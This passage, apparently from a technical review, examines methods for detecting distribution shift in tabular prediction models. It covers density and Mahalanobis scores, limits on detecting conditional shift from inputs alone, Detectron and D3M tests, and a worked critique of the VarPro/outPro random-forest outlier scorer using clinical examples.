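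More generally, if the signal variables x_S are independent of the noise variables x_N, then log p(x) = log p(x_S) + log p(x_N). The second term adds variation unrelated to the outcome. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes an earlier method by Ren and colleagues that splits the density this way and fits two models to separate the relevant part from the noise.

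In practice the density also has to be estimated, which gets harder with each added variable. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 100,000 cells for 5 variables and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 variables, nearly all of them empty. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) suggests that irrelevant variables are a greater problem for anomaly detection than for prediction. A prediction method can use outcomes to identify which variables matter, but an anomaly detector without labels must rely on the user's choice of variables.

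*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a measurement x is uniform between 0 and 1 across patients, so every value has a density of 1. If a laboratory records x² instead, the density is 5 for a patient with x = 0.1 and about 0.56 for one with x = 0.9. Judged by density, the second patient now looks more unusual than the first, although neither patient has changed.

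Despite these problems, density detects anomalies fairly well in many ordinary tables. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested normalizing flows, neural networks that estimate density by transforming the data into a simple distribution. Across 47 tabular datasets, the flow had the highest average AUROC of 14 detectors, at 0.86. On images, however, such models often give anomalies a higher density than normal cases. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to tables having fewer variables, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them. They treat genetic data as an exception. They tested how well the detectors find anomalies, but didn't test whether a model predicts those cases badly.

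### When variables outnumber cases

Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are at least as many variables as training cases. For example, two patients plotted on two variables always lie on a line, and the data have no variance at right angles to it. Since Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, it would divide by zero. In general, n training cases vary in at most n − 1 directions.

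Lu and Ishwaran's breast cancer data include 78 patients and, even after filtering, 475 gene measurements. If 62 patients are used for training, their measurements vary in at most 61 directions, leaving at least 414 with no variance. Lu and Ishwaran therefore had to leave the ordinary Mahalanobis score out of their comparisons on gene data.

One workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variance. But when the n training cases vary in all n − 1 possible directions, they all get the same distance from the mean, (n − 1)/√n, or about 7.7 for 62 patients, so the 95th percentile of the training scores is useless as a threshold. Another workaround is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting. If a new patient differs from the mean by e in a direction without training variance, this adds e² divided by the constant to the squared distance, so the score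 depends heavily on the constant.

More specialized methods can fail as well. *High dimensionality* (2019) describes a test of five outlier detectors on 500 simulated datasets of ordinary, normally distributed data, each with 40 cases and 2,000 variables. The detectors flagged far more outliers than they should have, although two of them worked well on datasets with only five variables.

### The case for checking every variable

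Which variables a detector should use depends on the shifts it will meet. If OOD inputs have density q(x) and training inputs have density p(x), the best possible score is the ratio q(x)/p(x). *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that low density in the full space is the optimal score when OOD inputs are spread uniformly, because q(x) is then constant. If the shift affects only the signal variables, and these are independent of the noise variables, then

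q(x)/p(x) = q(x_S) p(x_N) / (p(x_S) p(x_N)) = q(x_S)/p(x_S).

The noise variables cancel out, and the best detector ignores them. But the user rarely knows in advance which kind of shift will occur.

Full-space distance works best when a shift is spread over many variables. Suppose every variable moves by half a standard deviation. A test on a single variable flags about 8% of shifted cases, while squared distance flags about 50% with 100 variables and more than 99.9% with 1,000. Detection gets easier here with more variables because each one adds evidence of the shift.

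Moving to a different hospital system often changes many variables at once. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues treated one intensive-care database as in-distribution and the other as OOD, three full-space methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 in both directions. They did much worse at detecting smaller differences. When patients over 70 were in-distribution and younger patients from the same database were OOD, no method had an AUROC above 0.57.

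Noise variables can also help reveal an odd value in a signal variable. For example, height may have no bearing on survival once weight is known, but it can still help reveal a mistyped weight. If the other variables explain a share R² of the variance of a standardized variable, shifting that variable alone by δ adds δ²/(1 − R²) to the mean squared Mahalanobis distance. With R² = 0.9, a shift of 3 adds 90, compared with 9 when R² = 0, and a detector with 100 variables catches it more than 99% of the time.

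A fitted model may also rely on noise variables. In a linear regression on 100 cases, the estimated coefficient of an independent, standardized noise variable is typically about a tenth of the residual standard deviation (the spread of outcomes around the model's predictions). A shift of ten standard deviations in that variable would then move the prediction by about one residual standard deviation, which may be a serious error. With 10,000 cases, the effect would typically be a tenth as large. Shortcuts in the training data can cause larger errors that more data won't remove. In the Waterbirds dataset, one of those Nguyen and colleagues used, photographs usually show waterbirds against water and land birds against land. The background adds no information about the species once the bird is visible, but accuracy fell by 11.6 points under a shift toward the rarer combinations.

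An unusual value in a noise variable can also indicate that a case comes from a different source. Suppose the unusual blood marker readings come from a second hospital, where five-year survival for patients with the same signal variables is 45% instead of 60%. The marker doesn't affect survival, and within the first hospital it is noise. But the unusual readings identify patients for whom the model's prediction is 15 percentage points too high, so the alarm is justified. The two intensive-care databases do have different overall death rates, 12.6% and 6.8%, but this could be because one has sicker patients and not because P(Y|X) differs.

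Finally, restricting a detector to signal variables requires identifying them first. Lu and Ishwaran list mistakes at this step as a limitation of their method. If the selection leaves out a signal variable that is independent of the rest, the detector will flag shifts in that variable no more often than it flags ordinary cases.

A hospital can run both checks and keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 5% by setting each threshold for 2.5% false alarms. In the example with 1,000 variables, where one known signal variable shifts by 3, the two checks together would flag at least 78% of shifted cases. A test on that variable alone would flag 85%, and full-space distance alone would flag 7.5%.

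## Can inputs alone reveal that the conditional outcome distribution has changed?

Inputs alone can't reveal a conditional shift unless the user assumes something about which changes occur together. This limit applies to every input-based score, including one that uses only the signal variables.

### The basic limit

Imagine two worlds with the same input distribution P(X). In one, outcomes follow the training distribution P(Y|X), and in the other they follow a different P\*(Y|X). If a detector flags inputs whose score s(x) exceeds a threshold c, the probability of a flag is

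P(s(X) > c) = Σ P(X = x), summed over all x with s(x) > c.

No outcome appears in this sum, so it has the same value in both worlds. It is the false-alarm rate in the first world and the detection rate in the second, so the two rates are equal. This holds however the score depends on a fitted model and on the training outcomes, because both worlds share the same training data.

Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because a sample of n independent inputs has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does anything computed from it. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves this for images whose correct labels change while the images stay the same. If both worlds are equally likely beforehand, the best guess about which one produced the images is wrong half the time. The proof doesn't rule out detection from other information, such as an announcement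 that the labels have changed.

Suppose the hospital that introduced a drug its model has no input for treats 1,000 cancer patients a year and uses a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the same kinds of patients keep arriving, the detector flags about 50 a year both before and after the drug is introduced, even though five-year survival for some patients has risen from 60% to 80%. News of the drug might attract patients with longer tumors, and the detector might then flag more people. But it would flag just as many if the drug were useless and the same patients had come because of an advertisement.

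### When an unmeasured variable changes

As in the earlier example of unrecorded smoking, P(Y|X) can change even if nothing about the disease or its treatment does. Let U be the missing variable. By the law of total probability,

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,u) P(u|x), summed over all values u.

The first factor describes how outcomes depend on the inputs and U. The second is the share of patients with inputs x who have each value of U. A change in the second factor alone can change P(y|x).

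For example, suppose some tumors grow slowly and others grow fast, and the hospital doesn't record which. These are the figures for 65-year-olds with 4 cm tumors and two cancerous nodes:

| | Training | New |
|---|---|---|
| Share with slow-growing tumors | 25% | 75% |
| Five-year survival, slow-growing | 90% | 90% |
| Five-year survival, fast-growing | 50% | 50% |
| Five-year survival, all | 60% | 80% |

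Survival rises by as much as it did with the drug. If growth speed is unrelated to the recorded inputs, P(X) stays the same and no input-based detector can detect the change.

An unmeasured variable often affects the inputs too. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) points out that a change in P(U) can then alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once, while P(X,Y|U) stays fixed. Suppose a simpler model's only input is whether a tumor is small. If 80% of slow-growing tumors and 40% of fast-growing ones are small, and survival depends only on growth speed, as in the table, then raising the share of slow-growing tumors from 25% to 75% raises the share of small tumors from 50% to 70%. Survival rises from 66% to 84% for patients with small tumors, and from 54% to 70% for those with large ones.

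A hospital that tracked the share of small tumors would detect a change. A detector that looks for unusual individual patients probably wouldn't, because half of the training patients had small tumors. But the hospital couldn't conclude from this alone that survival at each tumor size had changed, because earlier screening could also raise that share.

An analyst with data from several populations can sometimes use the inputs to infer how the conditional outcome distribution differs between them. Reddy and colleagues simulated environments that differed in the mean of U. The outcome rose with X within each environment but fell with X in a regression on the pooled data. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles, recovered the correct direction because these summaries carry information about U. This approach requires outcomes from several training environments,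 and the link between the summaries and U must also hold in the new environment.

### When poor support is a useful warning

A detector like Lu and Ishwaran's can help to the extent that conditional shifts or wrong predictions tend to come with inputs that are poorly supported in the signal variables. Suppose a detector flags 80% of poorly supported patients and 5% of well-supported ones. If 90% of the badly predicted patients are poorly supported, the detector flags 72.5% of the badly predicted patients (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5%). If only 10% of them are, it flags 12.5%. A hospital can't tell from inputs alone which case applies.

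The assumption held in one of the tests by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, 2025). They trained a model on hospital patients aged 18 to 52 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to mixtures of age groups. Performance fell clearly as the share of patients outside this range grew, and all the monitoring methods they compared detected the shift. Age is an important predictor of death, and the model had no training cases at the new ages.

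The assumption fails for the unrecorded tumor types. The new patients have ordinary ages, tumor lengths and node counts, and the detector flags only 5% of them, yet the model's survival estimate for them is 20 percentage points too low.

### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means building a model for a new population from training cases with known outcomes and unlabeled cases from the new population. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift isn't enough to make this possible, even if the two input distributions are also very similar.

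In a medical version of their example, every training patient has a tumor measuring an odd number of micrometers and dies, while every new patient has one measuring an even number and survives. No exact length occurs in both groups, so a single P(Y|X) fits both and covariate shift holds trivially. The two groups have nearly the same share of patients in any interval of lengths. Yet a cut-off rule fitted to the training data predicts death for everyone and is wrong for every new patient.

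The proof again compares two worlds, one where all the new patients survive and one where they all die. The learner gets the same data in both, so it makes the same predictions. Its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Ben-David and colleagues note that the result still holds if the supports overlap because each population gives its missing points a very small probability. A training sample of realistic size would still be unlikely to include those points.

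Earlier work had shown that two other conditions are enough together. The input distributions must be similar, and a single rule must predict well in both populations. The second condition requires a small value of

λ = min over rules h of (error of h in training + error of h in the new population).

λ depends on the new population's outcomes, so nobody can check this condition from inputs alone. The condition is also very hard to meet when outcomes are uncertain. If 60% of patients in each population survive and the inputs don't help predict which ones, the best yes-or-no rule is wrong 40% of the time in each population, so λ is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 even without a shift.

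Analysts often try to correct for covariate shift by weighting training cases that resemble the new ones more heavily. Ben-David and colleagues show how this can backfire. In their example, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The outcome in the training data is 0 when the input is between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 otherwise. The model can only predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it.

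Without reweighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every new case. With reweighting, it learns from the training cases above 0.9 and predicts 1 instead. If P(Y|X) hasn't changed, reweighting takes the model from always wrong on the new cases to always right. If the outcome above 0.9 has switched to 0, reweighting takes it from always right to always wrong, but the analyst has the same data in both situations.

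### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating how well an existing model performs in a new population is, in general, no easier than building a new model. An analyst can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new population only if the training distribution, the new input distribution, and any assumptions about the shift together determine the new P(Y|X). If two versions of P(Y|X) remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other.

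Garg and colleagues point out that covariate shift and label shift are each strong enough assumptions, but that they lead to different answers. Take the earlier readmission model, and suppose the share of patients aged 60 and over rises from 20% to 30%:

| | Training | New, assuming covariate shift | New, assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share aged 60 and over | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Readmission rate, under 60 | 10% | 10% | 42% |
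| Readmission rate, 60 and over | 30% | 30% | 74% |
| Readmission rate, all | 14% | 16% | 52% |

Under label shift, the age mix within each outcome group stays fixed, so 43% of readmitted patients and 16% of the others are still 60 or over. The overall share of patients who are 60 or over can reach 30% only if 52% of patients are readmitted. The model's risk estimates are then more than 30 percentage points too low for both age groups, whereas under covariate shift they are exactly right. To choose between these assumptions, the hospital needs to know why its patients are older.

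Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate accuracy, called average thresholded confidence. If a classifier is right on 80% of held-out training cases, the analyst finds the confidence level that 20% of those cases fall below. If 35% of new cases fall below the same level, the estimated accuracy is 65%. Across image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. The estimate is accurate only if the share of cases below that level still matches the error rate. When P(Y|X) changes but P(X) doesn't, that share and the estimate stay the same, however much the true accuracy has changed.

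*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves a related limit. To estimate a model's error, even an evaluator who can query the model on any number of fresh unlabeled inputs needs at least as many labeled cases as the VC dimension of the class of possible true rules. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases to which rules in the class can assign every combination of yes and no.

For survival times, assuming label shift may not be enough. Suppose tumors are small in 20% of patients who die in the first year, 50% of those who die in the second, and 80% of those who die later. If half of the tumors in a new population are small, that could be because all of its patients die in the second year, or because half die in the first year and half after the second. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) therefore adds a condition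 on the form of the survival model. Several standard models with a specified shape meet this condition, including one in which every patient's hazard is a multiple of a common Weibull curve.

### Tests based on disagreement between models

Some tests look for new inputs on which equally good models would disagree. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces one called the Detectron. It trains additional classifiers to match the training labels while disagreeing with the original classifier on as many new cases as possible. Matching the training labels takes priority. With 50 new cases, each disagreement has a weight of 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 counts for less than matching one training label.

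The Detectron then repeats the procedure with held-out cases from the training distribution. If disagreement is much easier to produce on the new cases, the training data don't determine the correct answers for them, and the test raises an alarm. On heart disease data from several health systems, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected a harmful shift 24% of the time from 10 patients and 82% of the time from 50. A version that measures the spread of the classifiers' predictions detected it 45% of the time from 10 patients and 100% of the time from 50.

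Ginsberg and colleagues assume that P(Y|X) is fixed, and say that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that can be identified without labels. But the inputs can show only that P(X) has changed, and it remains an assumption that P(Y|X) stayed the same. If only P(Y|X) changes, disagreement is just as hard to produce on new cases as on held-out ones, so the test raises an alarm 5% of the time.

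The test can also raise false alarms. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, describe a perfect classifier applied to inputs that have moved into a new region. If another classifier fits the training data equally well but gives different answers in that region, the Detectron would raise an alarm even though the original classifier makes no mistakes.

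Nguyen, Shui and colleagues developed a test called D3M. It draws many versions of the model's last layer from a probability distribution learned during training, then finds the version whose predictions differ most often from the model's own. If that disagreement rate is unusually high compared with the rate on held-out data, D3M raises an alarm. D3M takes less computation than a test that trains new classifiers for each batch, and it doesn't need the training data after deployment.

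On the hospital data, D3M rarely raised alarms when the researchers trained the model on patients from before 2018 and applied it to later ones, a change that barely affected performance. Its detection rates on small batches varied widely between runs, averaging 69% on 50 heart disease patients with a standard deviation of 33 points. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove their guarantees only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. They also define a harmful shift as one that always involves a change in P(X), which excludes the case of the new drug.

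### Monitoring predicted errors

Amoukou and colleagues take a different approach. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input, then track how often the predicted error is high. Let E be the actual error, let q be the level above which it counts as high, and let S = 1 when the second model predicts a high error. Then

P_new(E > q) ≥ P_new(S = 1) − P_new(S = 1, E ≤ q) ≥ P_new(S = 1) − P_train(S = 1, E ≤ q).

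The first inequality holds because the high-error cases include all those that the second model correctly identifies. The second requires the assumption that cases wrongly predicted to have high errors are no more common in the new data than in the training data.

For example, suppose 12% of held-out training cases have high errors. The second model predicts high errors for 10% of all cases, 8% correctly and 2% incorrectly. If it later predicts high errors for 18% of new cases, the assumption implies that at least 16% really have them. The method raises an alarm if the gap between 16% and 12% is larger than its allowance for sampling error, which remains valid however often the user checks the data.

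The assumption held in about half of the tests by Amoukou and colleagues, and when it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. But the assumption protects only against false alarms and doesn't guarantee detection. After a pure conditional shift, the second model predicts high errors exactly as often as before, even if the first model is now wrong about everyone.

In one set of tests, Amoukou and colleagues removed either most of the training cases on one side of a variable's median or all the cases in one category, and later brought them back. These conditions were favorable to the method because P(Y|X) stayed fixed and the new cases came from regions with little training data. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false.

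They also trained models to predict whether people in one US state earned more than $50,000 in 2014, then applied them to other states and years. Here the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, though 2% of its alarms were false. Differences in P(Y|X) between states may explain some of the misses. The method may also have missed shifts because the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, and small increases are hard to detect.

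In a comparison on health survey data, the Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues' method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. The comparison may be unfair to the Detectron, because the way the researchers set it up may have caused some of its false alarms. On batches of 100 cases with no shift, it raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 tests, whereas a test properly calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 85.

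Some newer methods use a small number of true outcomes along with many predicted ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's error over time this way. It assumes the cases used for calibration are independent draws from a fixed distribution on which the model is known to perform well. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) describes simulations in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. Adding unlabeled cases to a test on labeled ones made the test considerably more likely to detect the change. The labeled cases are essential, because the unlabeled ones have the same distribution whether or not P(Y|X) has changed.

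## How does outPro score an input from a fitted random forest?

outPro uses a random forest's rules to find training cases that resemble a new input. It then scores the input by its average distance from those cases, counting only the signal variables. To identify these variables it relies on VarPro (short for "variable priority"), which Lu and Ishwaran had published the year before.

### How VarPro measures importance

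A tree rule defines a box in the input space. Removing the rule's conditions on one variable gives a larger box, called the release region for that variable. VarPro compares the average outcomes of the training cases in the two boxes, which should be nearly equal if the variable is noise and usually differ if it is a signal variable.

Take the 65-year-old cancer patients with two cancerous nodes, whose five-year survival is 80% minus 5 percentage points per centimeter of tumor. One rule selects those with tumors of 3 to 5 cm and heights of 170 to 180 cm. Suppose that tumor length is unrelated to height, and that tumors average 4 cm inside the box and 6 cm among all these patients:

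| Region | Average tumor | Average survival | Difference from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's own box | 4 cm | 60% | |
| Height released | 4 cm | 60% | 0 points |
| Tumor length released | 6 cm | 50% | 10 points |

A single rule can mislead. If tumors averaged 4 cm among all these patients, releasing tumor length would also give a difference of zero. A rule for tumors averaging 8 cm would then still show a difference of 20 points, so VarPro averages over many rules. With θ(k) for the average outcome in the box of rule k, and θ(k, s) for the average after releasing variable s, the importance of s is

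Δ(s) = Σ vₖ |θ(k, s) − θ(k)|, summed over all rules k.

The weights vₖ add up to 1 and are proportional to the number of cases in each box. For a target other than the mean, VarPro averages a function g(Y) of the outcome instead of Y. Censored survival times need a modified version.

### Why noise variables score close to zero

With finite data, the two averages differ by chance even for a noise variable. If a rule's box holds 25 cases, its release region holds 100, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the typical difference is about 0.14σ. With 100 times as many cases in each region, it falls to 0.014σ. Using more rules doesn't remove this error, because absolute differences can't cancel.

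Lu and Ishwaran prove that the importance of a noise variable tends to zero as the number of training cases n grows. Their main conditions are:

- g(Y) and its conditional mean ψ(X) have finite variance, and ψ changes smoothly with the signal variables.
- The boxes become arbitrarily narrow along every signal variable.
- The number of cases in each box grows faster than √n log n, and the number of rules grows no faster than log n.
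- The weights don't concentrate on boxes where ψ or its slope is extremely large.
- The rules come from different data than the averages.

The boxes have to be narrow because noise variables can be correlated with signal variables. In the readmission example, grey hair is noise, but it is more common among older patients. Suppose the risk of readmission rises by one percentage point per year of age. A rule selects grey-haired patients aged 50 to 70, whose average age is 63. Releasing hair color adds younger patients and lowers the average age to 60, so the average risk falls by 3 points and hair color looks important. If the rule covered only ages 60 to 61, the difference couldn't exceed 1 point.

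For 2,000 training cases, √n log n is about 340. This isn't a literal minimum, because the theorem restricts only rates of growth. But ordinary forests often split until a terminal node holds only a few cases, which is far from the situation the theorem describes. Lu and Ishwaran show that a tree that splits at random meets both conditions on the boxes. Their experiments used a different kind of tree, which tends to split on variables that looked promising in a preliminary regression and a preliminary forest.

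Signal variables have no equally strong guarantee. A second theorem gives the limit of their importance, which depends on the size of the effect and on how the inputs are distributed. Lu and Ishwaran expect this limit to be above zero in general but don't prove that it always is.

VarPro builds rules from about 63% of the data and computes the averages from the rest. Lu and Ishwaran repeated this 500 times with new random splits and divided each variable's mean importance by its standard deviation across the repeats. They selected variables whose standardized importance exceeded a cut-off, which was either a fixed value such as 2 or chosen to minimize a forest's prediction error.

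### What goes wrong with permutation importance

The best-known alternative is permutation importance, which Breiman introduced along with random forests. It shuffles one variable's values among the out-of-bag cases and measures how much the forest's prediction error rises. But shuffling creates artificial cases. If height and weight are correlated, shuffling weight can produce a patient who is 190 cm tall and weighs 45 kg. The forest has no training data near such a patient, so its prediction may be badly wrong, and weight may look important even if it is noise.

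VarPro uses only real cases and their recorded outcomes, but Lu and Ishwaran point out that its released average can also be written as a permutation. In this permutation, each training case takes every other case's value of s in turn but keeps its own outcome. The resulting artificial case falls in the rule's box exactly when the original case lies in the release region and the borrowed value meets the rule's conditions on s. Every case in the release region therefore lands in the box equally often, so the average of the kept outcomes in the box equals the ordinary average over the release region. Permutation importance replaces the kept outcomes with the model's predictions at the artificial points, so its average generally differs from the release-region average.

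Lu and Ishwaran tested permutation importance and VarPro on simulated data with three classes, nine signal variables and eleven noise variables. Three of the noise variables had a correlation of 0.9 with a signal variable. For each class, permutation importance misidentified two or three noise variables as signal, while VarPro misidentified none. On 20 simulated regression problems with correlated inputs, the two methods ranked variables about equally well. VarPro was better at setting the cutoff between signal and noise, which matters because outPro has to select a set of variables.

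### From rules to neighbors

Lu and Ishwaran describe outPro as an algorithm that scores a new input x as follows:

1. Fit a random forest to the training inputs and outcomes.
2. Use VarPro to select the signal variables and give each one a weight w_s.
3. Find every rule whose box contains x. Each tree has exactly one.
4. For each of these rules, release one signal variable s at a time. Whenever a training case lies in the release region, add 1 to its count n_s.
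5. Combine each training case's counts into a proximity W, and keep the K cases with the highest W as neighbors.
6. Compute a weighted distance from x to each neighbor, and average these distances.

The proximity in step 5 depends on how often a training case appears in total and on how evenly its appearances are spread over the signal variables. With n for the sum of its counts and p_s = n_s/n for the share that comes from releasing s,

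S = Σ p_s (1 − p_s) and W = n S.

S is the probability that two of the case's appearances, drawn at random with replacement, come from releasing different variables. With q signal variables, S ranges from 0, when every appearance comes from releasing the same variable, to 1 − 1/q, when the appearances are spread equally across all q variables.

Lu and Ishwaran illustrate this with one rule, three signal variables and two training cases, A and B. Case A is close to x on all three variables and has counts (1, 1, 1). Case B is close only on the second and third and has counts (0, 1, 1). By the formula, W is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher.

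But a single rule can't produce the counts (0, 1, 1). A case in the release region for the second variable meets the conditions on the first and third. If it is also in the release region for the third variable, it meets the condition on the second as well. It then lies inside the original box and in all three release regions. For any one rule, there are only three possibilities:

- A training case that meets every condition adds 1 to all of its counts.
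- A case that violates only the conditions on one signal variable adds 1 to that variable's count.
- Any other case adds nothing.

Case B, which is far from x only on the first variable, should therefore have the counts (1, 0, 0):

| Counts | n | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A still ranks above B, so the mistake is in the illustration, not the algorithm. Counts of (0, 1, 1) can arise from two rules if a case violates only the second variable's conditions in one rule and only the third variable's conditions in the other.

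The standard measure of similarity in a random forest is the number of trees in which two cases share a terminal node. If a training case shares a node with x in *a* trees and is not counted in any other tree, all its counts equal *a* and W = (q − 1)*a*, so W ranks such cases in the same order as the standard measure. Unlike the standard measure, W also gives partial credit to cases that only one signal variable keeps out of the box.

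Lu and Ishwaran say that a skewed profile indicates a weaker relationship with x. However, an extra appearance never lowers W, even when it makes the profile more skewed. With two signal variables, W is the harmonic mean of the two counts. If the counts are (20, 20), W is 20, and raising the first count to 80 lowers S from 0.5 to 0.32 but raises W to 32. W stays below 40, twice the second count, however high the first count gets.

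Noise variables can still influence which cases become neighbors. If a tree splits on height, its rule keeps the condition on height whenever outPro releases a signal variable, and training cases on the opposite side of the split from the input get no credit from that tree. The 215 cm patient's neighbors might then be mostly tall people. This does little harm as long as their tumors and node counts are typical for this patient, because the distance in step 6 leaves out height.

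### How many neighbors?

Lu and Ishwaran recommend K = 50 or more to make the score stable. Fifty neighbors are a local neighborhood among 5,000 patients, but with 62 patients they are 81% of the training data. In the February 2026 version of their R package, varPro, the default K was a tenth of the number of training cases, up to 5,000 (*R/utilities_outpro.R*). That gives 500 neighbors for the 5,000 patients but only 6 for the 62.

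### When only one signal variable exists

If VarPro selects only one variable, that variable's share p_s is 1 for every training case that appears. S and W are then zero for all these cases, so outPro cannot rank neighbors. The paper doesn't discuss this situation, although a real outcome could easily depend on a single measurement.

The package avoids the problem by adding variables. In the source file *R/outpro.R*, also from February 2026, if no more than one variable passes the cut-off, the program reverts to using every variable in VarPro's importance table. The same rule appears in the November 2026 manual by Lu and Ishwaran. outPro may therefore bring back noise variables when the outcome depends on the fewest inputs.

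The weights limit the influence of noise variables. The package squares the importance values before scaling them to add up to 1, so importances of 2 and 1 become weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If one signal variable has an importance of 5 and nine noise variables have 0.5 each, the signal variable gets about 92% of the weight. But the counts in step 4 don't use these weights, so all ten variables have equal influence on the choice of neighbors.

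With many inputs, outPro can have the opposite problem of keeping too many variables. In the February version, the default cut-off on standardized importance was 0.79 for up to 250 predictors and zero for more. With a cut-off of zero, outPro keeps every variable in the importance table, and only the small weights on noise variables reduce their effect.

### Measuring the distance to the neighbors

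outPro standardizes each signal variable before measuring distances. Let δ_s be the absolute difference between x and a neighbor on variable s, in training standard deviations. The table below gives five of the distances that Lu and Ishwaran define, for a neighbor that matches x exactly on one variable and is 4 standard deviations away on another, and for a neighbor that is 1 away on both. The two variables are uncorrelated and have equal weights.

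| Distance | Formula | Differences (0, 4) | Differences (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, with ε = 0.01 | Π (δ_s + ε)^w_s | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| Manhattan | Σ w_s δ_s | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Euclidean | √(Σ w_s δ_s²) | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Minkowski, order 4 | (Σ w_s δ_s⁴)^(1/4) | 3.36 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis | √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e) | 4.00 | 1.41 |

In the last formula, e contains the signed differences, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the signal variables in the training data.

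The product is the paper's default. In the first row, one exact match makes the product small even though the other variable is 4 standard deviations off, so Lu and Ishwaran are wrong to say that it stays low only when x and the neighbor are close on all the signal variables. The other distances all rank the two neighbors in the opposite order.

The constant ε prevents the product from being exactly zero, but its size strongly affects the product when a variable matches exactly. *R/utilities_outpro.R* sets ε to a millionth of the median difference. If that median is 1, the product for differences of (0, 4) falls from 0.20 to 0.002. Exact matches are rare for finely measured variables but common for sex, cancer stage or the number of cancerous nodes.

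This makes the product a poor choice for rare combinations of ordinary values, such as the patient with a 1 cm tumor and fifteen cancerous nodes. Suppose half of this patient's neighbors also have fifteen nodes but have tumors 4 standard deviations longer. The other half differ by 1 standard deviation in nodes and 4 in tumor length. The product distance is about 0.002 for the first half and about 2 for the second, so the score is about 1. A patient whose neighbors all differ by 1 standard deviation on both variables gets the same score. With the Manhattan distance, the first patient's score is 2.25 and the second's is 1.

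The product also responds weakly to an extreme value in one of several variables. If five equally weighted variables each differ by 1, increasing one difference to 10 multiplies the product by about 1.6 and the Manhattan distance by 2.8. Despite these weaknesses, the product distance did well in some of Lu and Ishwaran's benchmarks.

The package's Mahalanobis option doesn't follow the published formula. According to *outpro*, the function's February help page, it uses absolute differences "by design". This discards the signs, which Mahalanobis distance needs to tell an ordinary combination from a rare one. In the earlier example of height and weight, the tall, light patient's distance would fall from 6.3 to 2.1, the same as the tall, heavy patient's (before the package applies importance weights). If the correlation were −0.8, both distances would be 6.3, so the ordinary combination would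 look rare.

The paper's remaining option comes from OPTICS, a clustering method that orders points by how densely other points surround them. Each neighbor has a core distance, the smallest radius around it that contains five points. The reachability of x from a neighbor is the larger of that neighbor's core distance and its distance from x. If the core distance is 0.5, an input 0.2 away has a reachability of 0.5, and an input 3 away has a reachability of 3. outPro runs OPTICS only on x and its K neighbors, and uses the reachability of x from the nearest dense group as the score, with no averaging. Neither the February source code nor the November manual lists this option, so anyone who wants to use it would have to program it.

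### Local neighbors, global weights

The forest's rules adapt to each part of the input space, but the weights w_s are the same everywhere, so a variable can raise an input's score even where it doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a blood marker affects survival only in patients over 60. VarPro selects the marker because it matters for those patients. For a 40-year-old, a good forest rarely splits on the marker, so the neighbors can have any marker value. If the marker has a standard normal distribution, a 40-year-old with an average value differs from these neighbors by 0.8 standard deviations on average. A 40-year-old whose value is 2 standard deviations above average differs by 2.0 standard deviations. The second patient gets a higher score even though the marker affects neither patient's survival.

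Choosing the nearest training cases instead would reduce this difference, because a large dataset may contain many young patients with a marker value near 2. The forest doesn't prioritize these patients because it correctly ignores the marker at their age. A weight that varied with x would address the problem more directly, but outPro doesn't have one.

### Inputs far outside the training data

Even an absurd value satisfies some rule in every tree. Suppose another record is identical to that of the patient with the 11 cm tumor, except that someone entered the length as 110 cm. If no tree has a cut point above 10 cm, both records satisfy the same rules and therefore have the same counts, values of W and neighbors.

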